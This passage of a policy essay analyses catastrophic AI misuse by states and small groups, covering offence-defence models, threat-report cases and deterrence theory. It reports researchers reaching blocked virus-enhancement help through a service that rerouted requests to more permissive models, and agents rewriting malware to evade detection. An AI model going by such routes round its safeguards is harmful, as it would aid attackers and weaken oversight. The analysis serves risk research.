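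Agents who know about the curse can correct for it by acting only when the benefits look large. In one of the paper's examples, the best threshold is an estimated value of 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four, rather than zero.

Critics reply that people who act alone have often done a great deal of good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false, and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis. It also quotes a concession from Bostrom and colleagues that it is "not at all clear" their advice would have had a net positive effect on history. That is a good reason not to apply the advice everywhere, but it is less reassuring about decisions that could kill millions of people, because earlier successes don't make up for one irreversible mistake. The essay is more convincing when it says that unilateral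 action by altruists is at most a minor factor in weapons technology, since the curse doesn't describe governments that intend harm.

The same model applies when each agent can block something good. The more states that must sign an AI treaty for it to take effect, the more likely one of them is to refuse wrongly, which is a reason to start with a small group.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

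Nick Bostrom has also proposed that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly suffer devastation unless it changes how it governs itself. According to *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of his article, devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies or world output falls by more than half for more than a decade. The hypothesis depends on three features of the present world: states can't reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, there is no effective global government, and people's motives vary so much that a few would use almost any weapon.

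In the formula, the danger is a discovery that makes the number of holders enormous. If each of a million independent holders has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, a catastrophe that year is practically certain. Focusing on Washington and Beijing would then work only until the capability spread, and after that, watching a few more governments would hardly help.

The main objection to stopping every small group is that it might take constant surveillance of everyone, backed by a powerful world government that could become a permanent tyranny. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* replies that critics often misread Bostrom, who says mass surveillance would be necessary only if a single malicious use of some biotechnology could start a pandemic that killed billions. Bostrom also treats the strength of the case for surveillance as roughly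 proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

Nobody has a good estimate of that probability. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) write that AI did not yet seem to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the survival of society, but that this may reflect only the current state of the technology. The three, two of whom work at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, say they have found no satisfactory response to very wide access to potent threats.

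### Using the head start for defence

Better defences would reduce the risk without any government having to monitor, negotiate with or disarm the followers. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling who gets a capability becomes less feasible as developers multiply, so societies should also reduce the harm it does once it has spread. A defence that stopped nine attacks in ten would cut each follower's chance of causing a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.01%. In the example, it would then take 405 followers, instead of 41, for their combined risk to exceed the leaders'.

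The leaders are well placed to build such defences because they see each capability first. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time before others get the capability an "adaptation buffer", which is the same period that Heim and Pilz call the "critical period". Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, which can focus on the few largest computing clusters, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. Policies of the second kind get harder to enforce every year because the capability keeps getting cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* similarly argues that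 real nuclear weapons are somewhat controllable because they depend on enriched uranium.

So Toner would use the buffer to prepare. Governments could train the operators of power grids and water systems, use the best models for defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. Much of this doesn't involve AI. Governments could also lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open-weight models or by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier.

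Toner considers the stronger claim that whoever has the best model can defend against anything less advanced. Toner thinks this works "to some extent in some cases", but only as one part of the preparation. Someone still has to turn the better model into a working defence and install it. The buffer between a capability first appearing and its spreading may also be too short. Toner worries that a new technique could suddenly make models that have already spread much better at hacking, or that operators of critical infrastructure will be very hard to reform. With open-weight models two to eight months behind the public frontier, any defence that takes years to build has to begin before the capability exists.

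### How offence and defence scale

Even a defence that is ready in time has to keep working as attackers get better tools. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that when both sides invest more, the attacker often benefits at first and the defender later.

One of their models covers zero-days, which are software flaws that the developers and users don't know about. A program has *N* flaws. With effort *A* the attacker finds *A* of them, with effort *D* the defender finds *D*, and each side's finds are random. As long as neither exceeds *N*, the expected number of flaws known only to the attacker is

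S = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose there are 100 flaws, and attacker and defender search equally hard. If each finds 20, the attacker has 16 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the number falls to 9, and if both find everything, it is zero. A head start helps the defender a lot in this model. If the defender finds 90 flaws before the attack, an attacker who later finds 50 will have only 5 that the defender missed.

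Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in ground invasions. A wall along half a border achieves little, because the attacker goes around it, as Germany went around the Maginot Line in 1940. A complete wall is much more than twice as useful as half of one. In both cases the defender can eventually cover every point of attack, and wins at any point that is fully covered.

Missile defence is probably different. If the defender launches one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor works 90% of the time, ten missiles produce about one hit and a thousand produce about a hundred. Even one hit in ten may be too many when an attack could kill millions. If both sides spend more, the attacker benefits, unless the defender can deploy enough interceptors to stop every missile.

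The software model leaves out the new flaws that developers keep adding. It also leaves out the possibility that both sides use similar AI tools and find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. Most importantly, it treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but in practice somebody has to write a fix and every user has to install it. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats finding flaws and responding to break-ins as separate tasks. Finding flaws early makes a break-in less likely, but only a faster response shortens one that happens. In one of the paper's examples, a defender who could invest in both spent about a quarter less to deter the attacker than one who could invest only in finding flaws.

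*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives a less optimistic account of heavy investment in defence. In its model, attackers can use AI to undermine the defender's AI, so the more the defender invests, the more an attacker gains from each extra unit of effort. An early defensive advantage can therefore shrink, though the outcome also depends on costs and on how each side responds to the other.

The phrase "offence-defence balance" covers costs, damage and the temptation to attack, among other things. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) expresses doubt that asking which side AI favours overall is very useful. Catastrophic risk depends on whether a particular defence stops a particular kind of mass killing.

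### Software

The closest thing to a deliberate adaptation buffer so far is Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its new model Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. The buffer lasted about five months, if Fasano and colleagues are right about when comparable models had spread. In June Anthropic also released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

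The gain to defenders is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Defenders most need to find flaws. The ability to exploit them helps defenders see which ones are urgent, but it helps attackers more directly.

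The PHP case went better for defenders. The programming language runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found in audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before they were fixed. Some organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites, TechTarget reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation.

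This supports the third premise. Researchers using leading models found the flaws, and one set of fixes was available to every website in the world, including those in states that could never have built such models. But five days is a short time, and careful intruders can go unnoticed. Attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits demonstrated. From then on, safety depends on how quickly each user installs the update, so protecting everyone is closer to a weakest-link problem, whereas finding the flaw was a best-shot one.

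### Biology

Defenders can fix a program in hours and copy the fix with almost no effort, but they can't protect people from a biological attack as quickly or easily. Pilz and colleagues expect leading models to help with software defence, but warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker even if the defender has the better model.

Timing is a large part of the problem. An outbreak that starts with 100 infected people and doubles every three days reaches 100 million in 60 days if nothing slows it. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Testing and manufacturing took most of that time. A model that designed a perfect vaccine in an hour would have saved only those first few days, although AI might also shorten some of the later steps.

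Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for future work, but their conditions suggest which defences could succeed. Nobody can prepare a specific vaccine for every pathogen that an attacker might design, so such vaccines can't cover every point of attack. Good masks, clean indoor air and drugs that work against whole families of viruses don't require defenders to guess the pathogen. With enough of them in place beforehand, most outbreaks might die out. This is why Toner's list emphasises stockpiles, disease monitoring and treatments that work against many pathogens.

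All of these take money and years of preparation, and Generous and colleagues point to a deep historical reluctance to pay for protection against threats that may never materialise. The buffer may also have ended already. Toner thought that, for known pathogens, it had begun when OpenAI said its Deep Research tool, released in February 2025, was on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices to create them. If open-weight models follow in biology as quickly as they do in general ability, they reached that level before the end of 2025. The third premise is therefore much weaker for biology than for software, and biology is where a mid-tier state or a terrorist group could most plausibly kill millions.

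### Who goes undefended

Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only defenders who invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about companies. It assumes that many "leading-edge" technology companies will invest, and some already spend on speculative AI defences, but it does not assume this of "trailing-edge" organisations, which attackers are free to target instead. Even in the United States, a bank with early access to a frontier model may be safer than ever while a regional hospital or water company is in more danger.

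The same gap exists between countries. Selected organisations got Mythos Preview in April, and everyone else had to wait. Whether that left other countries exposed depends on what those organisations did with it. A fix to widely used software protects a clinic in Kenya as well as one in California, if somebody there installs it, but a fix to an American company's private systems protects nobody else. Software that only a few poor countries use may get no attention from anyone with a frontier model.

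The leaders can't solve this by giving their best model to every government. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which measures that improve safety often spread capability too. A model that finds flaws in a country's power grid so that engineers can fix them could also find flaws in a neighbour's grid. The leaders could more safely share the model's outputs, such as software fixes, vaccine designs and methods for detecting new diseases, but recipients would then depend on what the leaders choose to look for.

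With North Korea or Iran, even that much help would be politically difficult. The United States might refuse to strengthen a hostile state's hospitals or laboratories, and the state might reject help if it were offered. But a pandemic that began there, whether by attack or accident, would spread to everyone else, so the United States has a selfish reason to want North Korea to detect an outbreak early and report it.

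## What mid-tier states can do with AI they did not build

The argument's fourth premise is that fear of retaliation and the wish to survive keep states from using dangerous AI to cause a catastrophe. This restraint matters only if a state could cause one. Russia, Iran and North Korea can all get capable models within months of the frontier, and developers and governments have documented much of what these states do with them. Most of it is familiar work such as stealing, spying and writing propaganda, done faster and with fewer people.

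### Three levels of harm

The lowest level is crime and espionage, in which victims lose money, secrets or privacy. It also includes covert propaganda. National disruption is an attack that stops essential services across a country or kills up to thousands of people. A global catastrophe kills millions.

Two of the three states reached the middle level years before ChatGPT. In May 2017, North Korea's WannaCry program disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England's National Health Service. A month later, Russia released NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine around the world and caused damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion. AI might make such attacks cheaper or more frequent, but these states could already carry them out.

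Much of the detailed public evidence on Russia and Iran comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so the typical case is milder. But the company sees only its own customers, and only one of the cases, which was about distillation, involved its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its monitoring works and that models with weaker safeguards are dangerous.

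### Theft and espionage

North Korea has used AI to make up for a shortage of skilled people. In an earlier report from August 2025, Anthropic described North Koreans who used Claude to win and keep remote programming jobs at large American companies under false identities. Their pay went to the government. Some could not write basic code or professional English without Claude. North Korea used to train such workers for years, which limited how many it could place.

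North Korea's largest known theft came in late October 2026, when hackers took more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Binance said the hackers had used fake job interviews and one of the exchange's own internal AI tools (The Korea Herald, *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft*, 2026). *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that a tampered developer download helped the hackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets.

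How much AI contributed is unclear. Fake job interviews and tampered downloads need no AI, so the only clear contribution in the company's account is the hackers' use of Binance's own tool. Greig reports that the hackers then moved the money in thousands of seemingly automated transactions, which ordinary scripts can do. TraderTraitor had already stolen about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. On this evidence, Binance's AI gave an already skilled group another way to break in, and there is no public sign that the group depended on a powerful model of its own.

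For catastrophic risk, the money may matter more than the method. At the price of the Indian shipment to Russia, $6.3 billion would buy about 185,000 H100 chips, more than the 145,000 needed to match Grok 4's training run in 100 days. But North Korea would first have to launder the money, find someone willing to sell that many chips, and secure the power to run them. Spending the money on missiles would be much easier.

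Russian spies rely on AI more heavily. Anthropic links one group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the code until it was no longer detected. Defenders usually slow intruders down by learning to recognise their tools, and this automation undoes much of that work. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

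Iran's security agencies have mostly used AI against Iranians. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units, one of which claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in one year. That unit used Claude to analyse about 155,000 social media posts and pick out 39 opposition accounts. The other built a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times tool and collected the identities of social media users. This surveillance can lead to arrest or worse for the people it identifies, but it does not bring Iran closer to being able to kill millions.

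### Influence campaigns

Russia and Iran also use AI to write and translate propaganda. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce daily material for a radio station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created. The operator also used it to draft employment contracts that required loyalty to Russia. Claude refused a request to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. In another case, staff and contractors of Russian state media used Claude as a sub-editor, which let them produce more copy than they could have written alone.

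People at three Iranian state propaganda institutions used Claude to write campaign plans and operating manuals, and to produce messages in six languages, with plans for 20. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, one of them attributed false claims to Western research institutions, including RAND, to make Iran's messages more credible.

Anthropic rates the reach of such campaigns on a six-step scale. The radio operation reached the fourth step and the Iranian ones the third. Most of the content Anthropic found, across all countries, drew little or no genuine engagement. The campaigns that reached real audiences mainly used radio and television stations that states already ran. AI had made the writing easier, but finding an audience was still hard. Propaganda could contribute to a catastrophe by pushing two nuclear powers towards war, though none of these campaigns came close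 to that.

### Iran's use of open-weight models

An Iranian agency that uses Claude could lose access at any moment, so it has a reason to run a downloaded model instead. Hamdi Malik argues in The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* (2026) that Iran and its allies are increasingly doing so. Part of the argument is an inference from Anthropic's cases, which involved Claude, to what Iran may be doing with models that nobody monitors.

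It is reasonable to infer that Iran runs AI models locally, since other governments already do. Anthropic found that a single consultant had used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. The finished platform runs on local models inside Mali, so banning the consultant's account did not stop it. If a Malian agency can run its own models, an Iranian one surely can. How Iran has used them is much less certain, and The Washington Institute calls this a developing blind spot.

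### Weapons and biological research

A few cases involve weapons. In one, a group in northern Yemen, in territory held by the Iranian-backed Houthi movement, used several copies of Claude as a small engineering team to write guidance software. The group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and another family of missiles. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. It had also built simulation software that works without Claude.

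Another operator, linked to Iran, compiled handbooks for targeting American warships from public sources such as ship transponders and captions on military photographs. In Russia, a team that Anthropic thinks was freelance wrote software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose human targets and detonate without anyone's approval. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded parts of it onto real circuit boards. The security company Recorded Future (2026) says Russia's AI drone technology and tactics could reach Iran. These weapons might kill hundreds of people, and a successful strike on a warship might kill perhaps thousands, but no such attack could kill millions unless it started a much larger war.

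Biological research comes closest to the highest level. Anthropic describes five cases in which scientists hid their location or identity to use Claude on work that could support either medicine or weapons. It does not name the countries, so its account doesn't show whether Russia, Iran or North Korea was involved, and it does not say that any of the scientists intended harm. One project, planned for a military research institute, concerned changes that could make a virus more dangerous. Claude's safeguards blocked those requests at first, but the service the researchers used to reach Claude later began sending such questions to more permissive models.

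The scientists got widely varying amounts of help. In a project on bird flu, the safeguards confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that these models gave mainly clerical help. In another case, the much stronger Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application, including the hypothesis and the design of the experiments, for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not think these cases show that an attack with Claude's help is imminent.

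| Case | What AI did | Harm so far | What it might lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's theft from Binance | The victim's own AI tool helped the hackers get in | Crime | Money for weapons or chips |
| Russian hacking of governments and drone makers | Ran the hackers' tools and rebuilt them after detection | Espionage | National disruption, if Russia used its access for sabotage |
| Russian and Iranian propaganda | Planned, wrote and translated it | Deception, mostly of small audiences | Political instability |
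| Iranian surveillance | Built software and sorted social media posts | Loss of privacy, and a greater risk of arrest | More effective repression |
| Iranian tracking of American warships | Compiled target lists from public data | Espionage | Deaths on the scale of national disruption |
| Yemeni rocket and missile programmes | Wrote guidance software | None known | Deaths on the scale of national disruption |
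| Russian drone swarm | Wrote control and targeting software | None known | Deaths on the battlefield |
| Virus research in unnamed countries | Planned studies, analysed data and drafted proposals | None known | A global catastrophe, if it produced a weapon |

AI has not yet helped a mid-tier state cause national disruption in any of these cases. But the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, expect the risk to grow quickly. Their joint warning of 22 June 2026, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, says that AI lowers barriers for malicious actors and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. It says of the coming change that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

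The agencies have access to secret intelligence, so their warning deserves to be taken seriously, but they named no state and cited no incident. They were mainly addressing business leaders, and the worst outcome they described was a major operational and financial crisis. Their advice to install updates faster, replace old systems, and limit who has access was conventional. That fits the attacks Anthropic describes, which mostly used familiar methods such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched equipment.

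### Whether AI helps states less than novices

Many people think governments gain little from AI because they already employ experts. A weapons institute with 50 virologists does not need a chatbot to explain virology, but a terrorist group with none might. If this view is right, the spread of AI mainly makes small groups more dangerous, and the revisionist states remain about as dangerous as they were.

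The opposite view is that governments are always short of specialists, and that AI lets a small service do the work of a large one. The Malian consultant did what would once have taken an engineering department. Similarly, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) found that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that only scarce, highly trained experts could do before.

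Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure AI's help in relative or absolute terms. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises a novice group's chance of building a pandemic weapon from 0.01% to 0.1% per attempt, and a state programme's chance from 40% to 50%. The novices' chance rises tenfold and the state's by only a quarter. But the state gains 10 percentage points and the novices 0.09, so it would take about 111 novice groups, each making one attempt, to add as many expected successes as the one state. AI can therefore add more to a state's chance of success than to a novice group's, even if the state learns less from it. Whether that makes the state more dangerous depends on how likely it is to try.

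AI seems to help both states and non-state actors with hacking, and it has narrowed the gap between them. Anthropic describes a lone French-speaking activist who used stolen access to Claude to attack 42 organisations, most of them connected with European politics, and got into at least 14. After reviewing 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in how well they coordinate AI agents, not in technical skill. If states lose their advantage in skill, more of the total cyber risk will come from non-state actors, and any particular state will be more marginal.

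### What the uplift trials measured

Controlled trials can measure uplift more directly, by comparing people given AI with people who have only the internet. The most realistic published trial in biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by the research organisation Active Site. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resembled steps in virus research. About 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis estimated the benefit at about 1.4-fold for a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

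*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate at answering biology questions as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. AI appears to help novices much more with answering questions about an experiment than with carrying it out.

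Both trials tested novices, so they provide little evidence about a state's scientists. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested both 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the two groups are hard to compare because the experts used a version of the model that did not refuse risky questions. Still, the results don't support the idea that experts benefit less.

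Evidence on hacking comes mainly from real operations and from tests of models working alone. Neither includes a comparison group of people working without AI. Anthropic can show that a Russian group worked quickly with Claude, but not how quickly the same people would have worked without it. The biology trials have a different weakness. They used models from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since. A trial that takes eight weeks to run and months to analyse is always somewhat out of date. Nobody has published a trial with the participants who matter most here, an experienced team with its own laboratory and a government's budget.

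### Knowledge that instructions leave out

The gap between answering questions and doing the work is consistent with *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), in which Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes, argues that biological weapons depend on tacit knowledge. These are skills that people acquire through practice and by working alongside others, and cannot fully write down. For example, a scientist may know from experience that a culture looks wrong without being able to say exactly why. When the Soviet Union set up anthrax production at a new plant in Kazakhstan, the staff had written procedures and help from specialists in the existing programme, but they still took years to make the process work.

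Management also matters, because scientists learn from one another when they can talk freely, and secret programmes tend to divide them into separate teams that know little about each other's work. An AI model could partly replace the advice of colleagues whom a scientist is not allowed to consult, but it doesn't solve the problem.

Models might replace some tacit knowledge by diagnosing failed experiments. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a warning from CNAS, an American think tank, that this could help non-state groups obtain biological agents faster. But a model has only the information the experimenter gives it, and an inexperienced experimenter may not notice the detail that matters. The Yemeni group had a similar difficulty with its rocket. Claude could write the guidance code and help look for the fault, but the group still had to build the rocket, fire it and measure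 what went wrong.

Tacit knowledge, often cited as a reason not to worry about AI and biological weapons, is a much better reason to discount terrorists than states. A government can pay a team to practise for ten years, and Russia has scientists and institutes that go back to the Soviet programme. Such a team already has the skills that AI cannot supply, so it is well placed to use AI to summarise the literature, design experiments and analyse data. North Korea's scientists have fewer foreign contacts, and may gain more from using a model to learn what researchers elsewhere take for granted.

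### Groups that states shelter

A state can also increase the danger by sheltering a group that is more willing than the state itself to use a weapon. Some terrorists have been willing to use weapons of mass destruction, but they have mostly lacked the ability. Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, recalls that in 2003 a militant Saudi cleric gave religious approval for using such weapons on large numbers of American civilians. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed only 13 people, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

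A host government could supply what Aum lacked, such as a secure laboratory, years without police raids and a few people with the right experience. AI would add planning and analysis. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* divides the expected harm from terrorism into how often groups try, how often they succeed and how many people they kill. It concludes that more wars outside the great powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, mainly by making attempts more likely to succeed. It also says the effect could be smaller or much larger, especially for biological attacks.

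Armed groups already use AI for more ordinary purposes. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram uses AI in combat and daily operations. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's overall effect on terrorism will be cumulative rather than revolutionary, with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. That forecast is sensible for the typical group, but catastrophic risk depends on the rare group with unusual skill or generous support from a host state.

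Juelich also co-wrote a paper with Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and others that Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled attack may occur and sketches two hypothetical scenarios. Falsifiable predictions made in advance are useful here because almost any attack can be made to look predictable afterwards. If mistakes can contribute to an attack, a state could contribute to a terrorist catastrophe without wanting one, for instance by giving a group access to a laboratory or an unguarded model for some lesser purpose.

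### How much the absence of a catastrophe proves

Nobody has publicly shown that AI has given Russia, Iran or North Korea a weapon that could kill millions. Russia and North Korea built their nuclear weapons without it. Even the worst cases that Anthropic chose to publish mostly involve crime and espionage, along with some unfinished weapons.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the yearly risk is low. Suppose that the three states have each had useful AI for four years, or 12 state-years in total, and that each had the same independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance of seeing no catastrophe is then (1 − p)¹², which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 22%, so the record can rule out only yearly risks higher than that. Ruling out a risk above 0.1% would take about 3,000 state-years without a catastrophe, or a thousand years for three states.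 The record is even weaker evidence about current risk because the models available in the first of those years were much weaker than today's.

The absence of smaller disasters is more informative. If AI had greatly increased these states' ability to do harm, attacks that shut down hospital systems or power grids would probably have come before any that killed millions. This reasoning works fairly well for hacking, where attacks come in every size and victims usually notice the large ones. It works badly for biology, because a government could work on a pathogen for years without harming anyone, and a programme that used downloaded models would not appear in any company's threat report. The record also doesn't show whether a state is unable to cause a catastrophe or is able and chooses not to.

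## Deterrence and regime survival as restraints

Russia has been able to kill millions of people with nuclear weapons for decades, and North Korea probably for years, yet neither has done it. The fourth premise explains this by fear. Its reasoning has three steps:

1. Rulers want above all to stay in power.
2. The victims of a catastrophic attack would find out who was responsible.
3. Their retaliation would end the regime.

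Rulers who understand this will refrain, whatever AI enables them to do.

### The theory

The reasoning comes from Cold War writing about nuclear weapons. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling pointed out that a deterrent threat needs an accompanying assurance. The opponent must believe that it will be punished if it attacks and left alone if it doesn't. Kenneth Waltz applied deterrence to new and weaker nuclear states in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), as part of his argument that having more nuclear states might make war less likely. He thought that even brutal or erratic rulers want a country left to rule, so a modest chance of devastating retaliation is enough to make them careful.

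A short calculation shows why the chance can be so modest. Suppose that a ruler cares only about staying in power. Let *s* be the chance of surviving without an attack, and *u* the chance of surviving after an attack that goes unpunished. The victims identify the attacker with probability *a*, and if they do, they retaliate hard enough to end the regime with probability *r*. Attacking improves the ruler's chances only if u(1 − ar) is greater than *s*, which means

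ar < 1 − s/u

For illustration, a secure ruler might have a 95% chance of surviving without attacking and a 97% chance after an attack that goes unpunished. Attacking then lowers the ruler's chance of survival if the risk of fatal retaliation is above about 2%, so deterrence can work on a secure ruler even if attribution is poor.

A pandemic or a self-spreading program would also harm the country that released it, which gives its rulers a reason to hold back even if nobody retaliates. The strength of that reason depends on what they believe. A government might think it could vaccinate its own people first, though a mass vaccination campaign would be hard to hide and would point to the culprit afterwards. North Korea closed its borders in January 2020 and reported no Covid-19 outbreak until May 2022, so its leaders might expect to sit out a pandemic. Rulers can also misjudge how far something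 will spread, as with NotPetya, which also hit Russian companies, including the state oil company Rosneft.

### Iraq in 1991

The standard example of deterrence is the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq did not use chemical weapons against the American-led coalition that drove it out of Kuwait. Iraq had used them heavily against Iran in the 1980s, so it had the weapons and was willing to use them. A week before the bombing began, US Secretary of State James Baker met Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva and delivered a verbal threat and a letter from President Bush to Saddam Hussein. The letter, which The Peninsula quotes, warned that the United States would not tolerate chemical or biological weapons "or the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields".

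Baker and Aziz both later suggested that the threat had worked, though neither was a neutral witness. Isegoria's *Saddam Hussein feared a U.S. nuclear strike during the Gulf War* quotes Baker as saying that Saddam recalled the substance of the warning when interrogators asked why he had held back. Aziz told an American interviewer in 1996 that using such weapons against such an enemy was "not wise". But Iraq did set fire to hundreds of Kuwait's oil wells, so the letter clearly did not prevent everything it warned against. Saddam may have judged that nobody would use a nuclear weapon over oil wells, which would be consistent with deterrence.

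In *Captured Documents*, David Palkki, who has studied the captured Iraqi records, lists three common explanations for why Saddam did not use chemical weapons: he feared American nuclear retaliation, he expected Washington to respond by overthrowing him, and technical problems and American air power made an attack impractical. Palkki finds that the documents and recordings do not fully support these explanations, even in combination. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, studied the related question of why Iraq did not use unconventional weapons against Israel and concluded that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal role. Iraq fired 43 missiles at Israeli cities, according to *Deterrence during the Gulf War of 1991*, and none carried an unconventional warhead.

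Saddam may also have been saving these weapons for a worse emergency. Iraq later told UN inspectors that it had filled 25 missile warheads with biological agents, and that commanders had advance permission to fire them if Baghdad came under nuclear attack. *Iraq versus the United States*, which draws on captured records of private conversations, describes how Iraqi leaders prepared for an American nuclear strike in case they misjudged what would provoke one. The coalition stopped well short of Baghdad, so the emergency never came. If this explanation is right, Saddam's restraint depended partly on the coalition leaving him in power, an assurance that Schelling thought every deterrent threat needs.

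Saddam was also hard to deter in other ways. *Deterrence and Saddam Hussein* asks why he invaded Kuwait, why he stayed to face a far stronger coalition, and why he attacked Israel, which almost everyone believed had nuclear weapons. He ignored most of the threats he received, and one ruler's conduct in one war is weak evidence in any case.

### Tracing an attack

Identifying the source of an outbreak can take years. The FBI took almost seven years to name the American government scientist it held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters, and governments still disagree about the origin of Covid-19. Major cyberattacks have been easier to trace. The United States publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry after seven months and Russia for NotPetya after eight.

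AI could make attribution harder. If thousands of groups can run the same downloaded model, finding traces of it at a laboratory or in malware won't show who used it. The institutions that gather evidence are also under strain. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, which National Defense University's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* identifies as a weakness for both detection and deterrence. In October 2026 the United States was reportedly limiting its funding for two leading international nonproliferation agencies (Stricker 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*). Koblentz (2026) writes in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that Washington had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

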